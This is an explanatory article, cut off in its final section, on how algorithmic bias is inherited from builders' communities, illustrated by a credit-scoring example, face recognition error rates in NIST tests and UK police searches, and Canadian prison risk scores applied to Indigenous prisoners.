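# Algorithmic bias inherited from other communities: how it enters automated decisions and how it is detected

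## What algorithmic bias is and how it can come from another community

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference that calls for justification, either in how an automated system treats groups of people or in how often it makes errors about them. These systems score, sort or flag people, and banks, hospitals, employers, police forces and welfare offices use the results to decide who gets a loan, a place in a care programme, an interview or a visit from an investigator. Most of these systems are built with machine learning. A developer gives a learning algorithm a set of past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm produces a model, which is in effect a formula for scoring new cases.

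A system's builders are the people and institutions that supply those past cases and decide what counts as an outcome, which facts about a person to record, and how high a score is too high. The people the system judges, the affected community, may have had no part in this work, and they may borrow money, speak, fall ill or attract police attention in ways the builders never considered. The system can then work tolerably well for people like its builders and badly for others, even if no one meant harm.

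### Statistical error, unfairness and illegality

In statistics, bias is error that consistently goes in one direction, whether or not it is unjust. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, while one whose readings scatter around the true weight is only noisy. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction between systematic error and random error, which evens out over many cases.

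Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias broadly as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. In their example, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of American speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population, but whether either is a moral bias depends on how the gap arose and what the distribution ought to be. A developer who fears that a model for allocating healthcare will preserve a bad status quo may deliberately train it on skewed data, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

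The same model for predicting which students will need support could be unbiased at one university and biased at another (Fazelpour and Danks, *Algorithmic bias*, 2021), so nobody can find bias by reading the code alone.

Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), in *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, call a system biased in the moral sense if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. Under this definition, neither a systematic error that leads to no unfair outcome nor a one-off unfair decision counts as bias.

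Under European Union law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people who share a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, note that the words "would put" allow an assessor to apply the test before anyone has been harmed. They add that a statistical gap between groups does not prove discrimination, though it can shift the burden of proof to the organisation that runs the system. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms one group. Under both bodies of law, an organisation may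 still be able to justify a measured difference between groups.

Some scholars dislike the term "algorithmic bias". Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports the complaint that such an abstract phrase makes racism or misogyny easier to accept, and makes harm look like an accidental side effect of technology. That is a fair warning about how institutions use the phrase, but a neutral term is still useful in practice. Gaps that look identical in a table can have quite different causes, and an investigator who has named the cause in advance is likely to stop looking.

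### Pre-existing, technical and emergent bias

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted the causes of bias in computer systems into pre-existing, technical and emergent. Their division is the oldest still in common use.

Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that are older than the system. It can enter through a designer's assumptions or through data, even when the data is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants on wealth and income. The average Black American has less of both than the average white American, partly because of past discrimination, so even perfectly accurate records will carry the effects of that discrimination into the bank's decisions.

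Technical bias comes from how a system is engineered, for instance when designers turn a quality into a number or divide a continuous scale into categories. Friedman and colleagues describe computerised punch-card voting in the United States, where the physical layout and long written instructions led less-educated voters to spoil their ballots more often.

Emergent bias appears only once real people use the system, usually some time after the design is complete, when the users, their values or the state of knowledge have changed. Much American educational software of the 1990s taught through competitive games, which put children from cultures that prize cooperation at a disadvantage. Word processors borrowed their logic from the typewriter, which didn't help people in countries that had never used typewriters.

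This third category, which Danks and London call transfer context bias, covers systems used on people their designers did not have in mind. It can arise without prejudice or bad engineering, because the software stays the same while the facts that made it work no longer hold. Their plainest example is a self-driving car developed for American roads and then used in Britain, where people drive on the left. A subtler one is a medical system that moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic and still assumes the hospital's resources. They concede that the boundary is thin. If the developers had intended the car for worldwide use from the start, the same failure would count as a fault in the training data. The label depends on what the builders said the system was for, which is a problem because they often do not say.

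Huyskes, Sapignoli and Primiero, in *Travelling ML Models Across Different Socio-Technical Contexts and Purposes*, distinguish a model's travel to a new place, a new purpose or both from its translation, the work of adapting it to its new surroundings. They argue that travel should always involve some translation, but that many models travel without any. One reason unadapted models fail, they say, is that models generalise from correlations in their training data, which may depend on local arrangements that nobody wrote down. Such arrangements can differ even between two communities in the same city. Even a model used only where it was built reflects the priorities of whoever was in charge there.

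### Where the builders' habits enter

Building a decision system involves a series of choices, and a habit of the builders can get in at each.

1. Goal: the builders decide what problem needs solving and whether software should solve it, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that the limited viewpoint of whoever holds power at this stage can affect everything after it.
2. Target: a vague aim has to become a quantity to predict, and a university that equates success with first-year grades will, as Fazelpour and Danks observe, mark down a group whose difficulties fall mainly in the first year.
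3. Sample: builders gather cases from people within easy reach, for example through a smartphone app, which misses many older and poorer people.
4. Labels: the recorded answers often come from human judgement, so if former employers forgive a man's missed days more readily than a woman's, a model trained on their references will rate women as less reliable.
5. Features: builders record facts that are informative and cheap to collect where they live, such as a bank history, and may omit the facts that would be just as informative about somebody else.
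6. Threshold: whoever sets the score at which the system acts is trading wrongful flags against missed cases, and may weigh the two by what they cost the institution.
7. Use: a judge or an administrator may read into a score something that the developers never measured.
8. New data: today's decisions shape tomorrow's records, because a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

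The remedy depends on which of these is at fault. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. The first has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The second has a model that rates female job candidates poorly. He also collects more records of women, but his model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings that people gave to candidates, and more ratings from the same raters bring more of the same prejudice. Describing both problems as "biased data" would hide the fact that his problem is in the labels.

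Sampling can also introduce bias. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite an experiment in which a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in Western ones. A proportional sample would not necessarily fix this. A group that makes up 5% of the population would make up only 5% of the sample, which may be too few examples for a model to learn from.

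Their framework also includes aggregation bias, which is not located in any single column of the data. It occurs when developers fit one model to populations that need different ones. A later version, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises, adds learning bias, where the developers' modelling choices widen an existing gap in performance.

### An example: credit records and savings circles

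Suppose a lender does business in community A, where nearly everyone borrows from banks. Its only rule is to refuse anyone without a credit record. The lender then opens a branch in community B, where people borrow through savings circles, where neighbours pay into a common pot and take turns drawing from it. Credit bureaus don't record this borrowing. Each community has 1,000 would-be borrowers, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default.

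| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, no credit record | 60 | 60 |
| Would default, has a record | 40 | 40 |
| Would repay, no credit record | 90 | 540 |
| Would repay, has a record | 810 | 360 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, is 10% in both places, so the people of B are no riskier than the people of A. Four common measures describe what happens to them.

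The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the good outcome, here a loan. It is 85% in A (850 of 1,000) and 40% in B (400 of 1,000). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of about 0.47. American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact in hiring.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged. "Positive" here means flagged as a defaulter. In A the lender turns away 90 of the 900 people who would repay, or 10%. In B it turns away 540 of 900, or 60%.

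The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. It is 40% in both communities, because 40 of the 100 defaulters in each have a credit record and get their loan. A lender who checked only this rate, the one that shows up in its losses, would conclude that the rule works equally well everywhere.

A score is calibrated if a given value corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in every group. In A, 60 of the 150 people without a record would default, a 40% risk. In B, 60 of 600 would, a 10% risk. People in B who do have a record would also default at a rate of 10% (40 of 400), so a missing record does not help predict default in B. The lender could refuse 600 people there at random and expect the same result.

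Grazioso and colleagues sort the many published fairness metrics under three criteria: equal selection rates (independence), equal error rates (separation) and scores that mean the same thing for each group (sufficiency). The rule fails all three. A gap of this kind is not always a fault. A doctor, for example, has no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis in men and women if the disease is more common in one sex. Where base rates differ, an imperfect system generally cannot have both calibration and equal error rates, a conflict that has dominated the dispute over criminal risk scores. Here the base rates are equal, so the lender cannot use that conflict to justify the rule's failures.

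#### Why deleting the group variable does not help

Excluding the applicant's community from the system does not prevent bias in this example, because the lender's rule already uses only the credit record. Of the 750 people without a record across the two communities, 600 (80%) live in B, so sorting applicants by record also partly sorts them by community. The missing record is a proxy, a measured feature that stands in for something else. The lender chose it as a sign of unreliability, but in B it indicates membership of the community instead.

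Real data contain many such features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lender whose data include ZIP codes (American postal codes) but not racial labels. Because housing in the United States is segregated, a model that uses ZIP codes to predict repayment may exclude largely the same people as a model that uses race. Researchers call leaving out the sensitive column "fairness through unawareness", and Fazelpour and Danks write that it "almost never succeeds".

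Deleting community membership from the data can also make matters worse. Suppose the lender trains a model on 20,000 past applicants, 19,000 from A and 1,000 from B, in the proportions shown in the table, without including each applicant's community. Of the 3,450 people without a record, 1,200 default, so the model will estimate a default risk of about 35% for anyone without a record. That is close to the true rate for A but three and a half times the true rate for B. This error is called aggregation bias, and here it falls on the smaller community. If the data included each applicant's community, an analyst could see within minutes that a missing record is useless for predicting default in B.

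Using that knowledge in the decision itself is harder, because American courts are often strict about any explicit use of a protected attribute such as race. A lender can avoid this problem by using the variable only for testing and finding a better feature for the decision. That feature might be the payment history that the savings circles record in their own notebooks, if someone at the lender knows the circles exist.

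#### Why overall accuracy can hide the harm

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The rule's accuracy is 87% in A, where it refuses 60 defaulters and accepts 810 good payers, but 42% in B. Over the 20,000 applicants of the mixed group, it is just under 85%. A manager who sees accuracy fall from 87% to 85% after the expansion has little reason for alarm, even though the rule refuses most of the good payers in B. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) also uses credit scoring to make the general point that a model can raise total profit while shutting out creditworthy minority applicants. Birhane adds that the problem also affects development, since engineers who tune a model for the best overall score may overlook errors on a small group.

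Accuracy also ignores how much each kind of mistake costs. A lender who refused nobody would be right 90% of the time in both communities, which is more accurate than the rule. The lender keeps the rule because a default loses more than a repaid loan earns. Suppose it loses five times as much. In A, refusing people without a record gives up the profit on 90 loans but avoids 60 defaults, which would lose as much as 300 repaid loans earn, so the rule makes sense there. In B, it gives up the profit on 540 loans to avoid the same loss. The bias therefore loses the lender money in B, which gives the lender a financial reason to check for it.

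That agreement between profit and fairness depends on a default costing five times the gain from a good loan. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias adopt the decision-maker's perspective, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. Suppose a default instead costs twelve times the gain from a good loan. Lending in B now loses money on average, whether or not applicants have a credit record, so a lender that maximises profit refuses all 1,000 people there. In A it still lends to the 850 with a record, because there the record separates good risks from bad. By the profit standard no bias remains, but 900 people in B who would have repaid get no loan because the lender has no useful information about them. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare, both between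 groups and within them.

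## Face recognition and the places where it is made and used

Face recognition software estimates whether two photographs show the same person. Phones use it to recognise their owners, border officers use it to check passports, and police use it to identify people in security camera images. The software mistakes strangers for each other far more often in some groups than in others, even though a photograph has no column for ethnic origin that a developer could delete. Where the developers worked has partly determined which groups are most affected. The number of people affected also depends on the threshold for declaring a match, which the user sets.

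### How software compares two faces

The software first finds the face in a picture. A neural network, a program whose many internal numbers developers tune on examples, then turns the face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Developers tune the network on photographs labelled by identity until pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that the finished network has no built-in representation of any particular person. It usually works on people who did not appear in its training pictures.

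The system then compares two faces by comparing their lists of numbers. One common method treats each list as an arrow of length 1 and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. If the lists had two numbers each, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) would score 0.6. Real lists are much longer, and each vendor uses its own scale, so scores from different products can't be compared directly. The system reports a match when the score reaches the threshold.

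In face recognition, a false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold for a match gives fewer false positives but more false negatives.

One threshold can give two groups widely different error rates. Suppose pairs of strangers score 0.4 on average in group A and 0.5 in group B. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 is four standard deviations above A's average, so about 3 pairs in 100,000 are wrongly matched. It is three standard deviations above B's average, so about 135 pairs in 100,000 are. The 0.1 difference in averages produces a 40-fold difference in false positives because a bell curve falls steeply that far from its centre. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces B's errors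 to about 3 in 100,000 and A's to about 3 in 10 million. Both groups then have far fewer false positives, but the ratio between them grows to 110.

A network trained mostly on faces like A's could produce this pattern, because it would separate A's faces finely and give strangers from B lists that are too alike. A user could equalise the false positives with a threshold of 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, but someone would first have to decide which group an unknown face belonged to. According to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority of systems use one fixed threshold. They criticise academic studies that compare false negatives while holding the false positive rate constant, since this hides how much false positives differ between groups at a single threshold.

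### Algorithms from East Asia and from the West

People tend to recognise faces of their own race better than others, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Phillips and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested whether software shows the same effect. From the entries to a 2006 international competition, they fused eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. They tested both on Caucasian and East Asian faces, at the low false positive rates that security work requires. The Western algorithm was more accurate on Caucasian faces, and the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces.

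The crossover makes this result informative. If the East Asian photographs had simply been of poorer quality, or the faces harder to tell apart, both algorithms should have done worse on them.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared the algorithms with people of Caucasian and East Asian descent, who judged the same pairs of faces. This time both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, which were the majority in the database, though the advantage was far larger for the Western algorithm. The volunteers showed the usual other-race effect, but their accuracy varied less with the race of the face than the algorithms' did. This experiment is weaker evidence than the first because it had to use few enough pairs for people to judge, and its measure of accuracy covered all false positive rates, including those too high for border control. Neither experiment could isolate the cause. Both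 used the developer's country as a proxy for the training photographs, and a fused algorithm may behave differently from the products it combines.

The best-known study of bias in face software, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The programs were wrong on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Such programs sort single photographs into categories and do not compare faces, search a database or use similarity scores. Grother and colleagues complain that journalists and campaigners widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not evaluated. This objection does not invalidate the findings about gender classifiers, but nobody can calculate a police system's false match rate from them.

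Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition in 2019. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so for the rest the researchers used country of birth in place of race and limited the analysis to 24 countries that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration.

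False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor below 3. On the immigration photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. However, a number of algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This resembles the 2011 crossover on a much larger scale. The training photographs are the most likely explanation, although NIST measured the algorithms' errors and did not examine their training data.

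Developers can be unfamiliar with communities in their own country. In the American mugshots, false positive rates were highest among American Indians. Women had more false positives than men across algorithms and datasets, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

The same algorithm can fail different groups depending on where it is used, because false negatives depended on the camera as much as the face. In mugshots, which police take with equipment standardised to give good pictures of all races, the algorithms missed Asian and American Indian people most often. In the poorer pictures from border crossings, they generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean most often.

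These results describe software from 2019, and even then the best algorithms were much better than the average. Some developers submitted highly accurate search algorithms in which NIST could detect no difference in false positives between groups. But more recent figures don't show that the problem has gone. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites research covered by the Federation of American Scientists on the top-performing system as of March 2025. That system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The figure apparently comes from NIST's continuing tests. It compares two extreme groups, and the errors could still be very rare, such as 358 per million against 1 per million. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many faces the user compares, and at what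 threshold.

### Searching the UK Police National Database

British police can search about 19 million custody images, the photographs that officers take of people detained at a police station. They submit a probe image, such as a still from a security or doorbell camera, and software from the German company Cognitec returns the custody images that most resemble it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test reports around 25,000 searches a month. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because the search happens after the event, unlike live systems that scan passers-by.

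The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran the test and published it as *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Some imitated custody photographs, and others were selfies or ordinary smartphone and camera pictures. The laboratory searched them against about 180,000 real custody images, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). The database held another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, so a correct match was possible. In 3,914 searches it held none, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match.

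The table uses the false positive rates to show how many of every 10,000 searches on people who are not in the database would return at least one false candidate. The last column shows the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database.

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Right person found, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91.9% |
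| 0.85 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 400 | 550 | 990 | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 240 | 1,860 | 2,370 | 3,850 | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 1,160 | 4,370 | 5,100 | 7,160 | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Looking at ethnicity and sex separately would have given rates of 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women, hiding the higher rate for Black women. One search can return several false candidates, so the number of people drawn into an investigation could be higher than the number of searches.

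The ratio between the two groups' rates is a poor guide here. At a threshold of 0.8, the Black rate is about 140 times the white rate, though errors on a single white volunteer could account for the whole white figure. At 0.7, the ratio is only about four, but the gap grows from 546 to 3,940 searches per 10,000. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the ratio while wronging far more people in every group.

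At 0.9 the test produced no false candidates, but miss rates still differed between groups. The software failed to return the right person in 2.1% of searches for Asian people, 8.7% for white people, 13.1% for Black people and 17.0% for Black men. A miss mostly harms the investigation and the victim of the crime, since police treat the person in the probe image as someone with no photograph on file. At 0.85 the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false positives, and the software still found the right person 97.4% of the time.

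These rates do not apply directly to police work. The real database is about 105 times as large, and each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a later report on a live system, uses the working rule that false positives grow in proportion to the size of the database as long as they remain rare. By that rule, the 0.04% rate for white people would rise to about 4%. The rule cannot hold for the Asian and Black rates, because it would put them above 100%, but they would clearly rise a lot too. The real database is also not evenly divided between groups, and a still from a shop camera may be much less sharp than the volunteers' photographs, which were generally clear, with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

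#### Who bears a false match

A false match in a retrospective search directly affects someone whose custody photograph is in the database, not the stranger in the probe image whom they resemble. That person may then have to explain to the police where they were. Most of the false candidates in the laboratory's test belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. A search for an unknown Black woman therefore puts other Black women at risk if police have ever detained and photographed them. In live recognition, the person at risk is the passer-by. Cameras in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who says officers then held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

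The laboratory also worked out who would appear at the top of the candidate list. With equal numbers of probes from each group and no threshold, 20% of the false top candidates were Black women and 13% were white men. A threshold of 0.7 removed about two thirds of the false results. It reduced them for every group, but most for white men, so Black women's share of the remaining false results rose to 37% while white men's fell to 4%.

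Police do not search for equal numbers of people from each group, so the laboratory recalculated the shares using arrest figures. Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false top candidates at 0.7. Asian men made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the candidates, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the candidates. The laboratory still assumed an evenly divided database. It concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias. That mix can differ from the local population. Ethnic minority people were 24% of those whom South Wales officers selected for on-the-spot face checks in 2025, but about 7% of the area's population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

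### A threshold raised and then lowered

The Home Office published these results in December 2025, but police chiefs had known the main finding for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, to reconstruct what happened. In September 2024 the chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

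The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the council's documents, the change significantly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The strength of that argument depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, the software still found the right person in 91.9% of searches at a threshold of 0.9, which suggests that a strict threshold loses few correct matches. If police images were as clear as the volunteers' photographs, most of the lost matches were probably wrong. But correct matches score lower when the picture is blurred, so with poor images the forces could also have lost many real leads. The 56% and 14% figures include both right and wrong matches, so they don't show how many real leads were lost.

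The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, about 2%, which suggests that few searches identify anybody. However, the total combines searches of the Police National Database with searches of a separate database of child abuse images, and police in England may search for different kinds of suspect. Forces could measure how often their own searches identify the right person by recording whether each candidate the software returns was correct.

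The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's own summary, the chance of finding a person who is in the database is over 99% "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's test, that chance was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so the setting was probably around 0.8 or lower. CaraComp reports that the police inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Even allowing for differences in how the two bodies counted, that rate is hard to reconcile with the stricter threshold of 2024.

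Outside regulators could not comment on the reversal because they did not know about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only learned of the problem the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias* reports that police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces in England and Wales, complained that nobody had told the affected communities either.

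### Human checks, better software and new laws

The Home Office replies that the software does not make the decisions. A trained operator examines the candidates, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and both must look for other evidence before acting. The laboratory's test deliberately excluded these human checks, so its error rates are not rates of wrongful arrest. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey. The commissioners' association agreed that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but said, in a statement reported by DIGIT, that this was "more by luck than design".

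His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on these checks in November 2026. In passages that Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian, the inspectors write that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some had not made enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces had also kept custody images they should have deleted, which exposes people who should not be in the database to false matches.

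These findings undercut the claim that the safeguards work every time, but don't show how often they fail. The lack of known wrongful arrests is also weaker evidence than it first appears. CaraComp lists incomplete records of searches among the inspectors' findings, and if nobody logs why a person became a suspect, a wrongful suspicion is hard to trace to the software. The Information Commissioner's Office had found similar gaps in its audits of forces, published in August 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* quotes the office's conclusion that compliance "remains inconsistent overall".

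Even a careful human check can repeat the software's mistakes. Phillips and colleagues found the other-race effect in people as well as in software, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people vary widely in how well they match faces, and that their results can depend on the demographics of both the reviewer and the face. A false candidate reaches the operator because the software rated two strangers as similar, and the operator may find them similar too.

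A stronger reply is that better software exists. The Metropolitan and South Wales police use an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, from the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, reports no variation between demographic groups in retrospective searches with it. The national database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current, and the company told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. This makes it difficult to describe the gaps as unavoidable, and harder to excuse a police service for keeping the old version.

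The Home Office had bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) put it through the same test. The highest score for two different people was 3051 on Idemia's own scale, and the lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3981. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981, the algorithm therefore found every person who was in the database and returned no false candidates for anyone who wasn't.

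At thresholds outside the gap, results again differed between groups. At a threshold of 2010, 9.1% of searches for Black women returned a false candidate, compared with 3.2% for white women, although only the differences between age groups were statistically significant. At 7727, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The gap could shrink in operational use. The highest-scoring wrong match will tend to score higher in a search of 19 million photographs than in a test with 180,000, and poor images will lower the scores of correct matches. The safe margin can be small. In its 2026 report, the laboratory judged a live system with a watchlist of 18,000 faces equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50.

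It is unclear whether police have started using the Idemia algorithm for their searches. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it operationally early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should be in service that year. Yet in their November 2026 report, the inspectors still described an algorithm that is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That suggests the old software was running when they gathered their evidence, though police may have switched since.

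A week before the inspectors reported, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out the government's plans for legislation that would create specific powers and duties for police use of face recognition, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The inspectors likewise found that "there is no comprehensive statutory framework", which made it harder for forces to know what the law allowed. The proposals were not yet law.

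The choice of threshold would be an early test for such a body. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended settings will be based on evidence and monitored for fairness in use. It also says that the police can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". Police chiefs used that discretion in 2024, when they raised the threshold because of the bias and lowered it a month later because forces wanted more leads.

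## Prison risk scores applied to Indigenous people in Canada

Staff in Canadian federal prisons, which hold people serving two years or more, use scoring tools to estimate how dangerous a prisoner is. Researchers developed several of these tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. *Indigenous offenders need a new path to justice* (Sinclair, 2026) quotes Department of Justice figures showing that Indigenous people (First Nations, Métis and Inuit) make up 4 to 5% of Canada's adults but 32 to 33% of people in federal custody. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving a life sentence, spent 18 years trying to get the prison service to check whether its tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

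Prison risk scores are harder to test than face recognition. A laboratory knows who its volunteers are, so it can count wrong matches the same day. To check whether a risk score was right, researchers have to wait years after the prisoner's release and then rely on police and court records, which are also biased.

### What the five tools measure

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada lists the five tools that Ewert challenged. The Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) assesses psychopathy, a personality disorder, but prisons also use it to predict reoffending. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG) estimate the risk of violent reoffending. The Static-99 estimates the risk of sexual and violent reoffending, and the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender estimates the risk of sexual reoffending.

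Some of these tools are actuarial, which means their developers followed released prisoners, found which recorded facts were associated with reoffending, and assigned points to those facts. The Static-99R, the current version of the Static-99, has ten items and gives a total between −3 and 12. Suppose a man leaves prison at 30. He has an earlier conviction for violence, courts have sentenced him on four earlier dates, and his victim was not a relative. He gets one point for each of these three facts and one for being under 35. His total of 4 puts him in the "above average" risk band, one point above the "average" band.

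The PCL-R relies more on the assessor's judgement. In *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, his own account of the case, Ewert explains that the assessor rates 20 items as 0, 1 or 2. Eight items form Factor 1, which covers personality traits such as superficial charm and shallow emotion. Nine form Factor 2, which covers lifestyle and past behaviour, such as juvenile delinquency, and the other three count only towards the total. Ewert's first assessment put him in the 100th percentile on Factor 1 but only the 51st on Factor 2, and his second put him in the 98th and the 61st. The VRAG and SORAG include the PCL-R score among their items, so an error in the checklist carries over into both.

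### How a score affects a sentence

The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, places each prisoner in maximum, medium or minimum security. Its briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security* (2026), explain that minimum security takes only prisoners with low ratings for danger to the public if they escape, likelihood of escape, and adjustment to prison life. Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* adds that test results can affect parole hearings and eligibility for escorted temporary absences, which are supervised trips outside the prison.

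These effects can build on one another. Some Indigenous programmes accept only prisoners with a low security classification or permission for escorted absences, so a score that is too high can keep a prisoner out of a programme that might have helped him earn parole. The Yellowhead Institute (2018), a First Nations-led research centre, argues that each more restrictive placement further reduces Indigenous prisoners' liberty at the next stage.

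Nobody knows how much the scores lengthened Ewert's imprisonment or made its conditions harsher. The trial judge found that they were one factor in decisions about his security level, his escorted absences and whether to recommend parole. But Ewert was serving life for murder and attempted murder, and he had waived every parole hearing he was eligible for. According to Ewert, a senior prison official admitted in cross-examination that the prison service had never studied how much weight its staff gave to actuarial results.

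### Eighteen years of complaints

Ewert began his challenge in April 2000, after reading the manual for an older Canadian risk scale, which warned against using the scale on "Aboriginal offenders". He asked why the newer tools were any different. The prison service admitted that it knew of no research validating them for Indigenous prisoners. It promised to obtain an outside opinion but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint, saying it was reviewing its tools. Two courts then dismissed his legal challenge as premature because of that review. The judge who tried the case in 2015 saw no evidence that the service had completed the review.

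Ewert also got access to internal emails through the litigation. In one from January 2003, an official at the service's headquarters predicted that he would win, adding "And rightly so!", and wrote that use of the tools "artificially inflates need and risk ratings". The email is good evidence of what officials suspected, but it contains no measurements.

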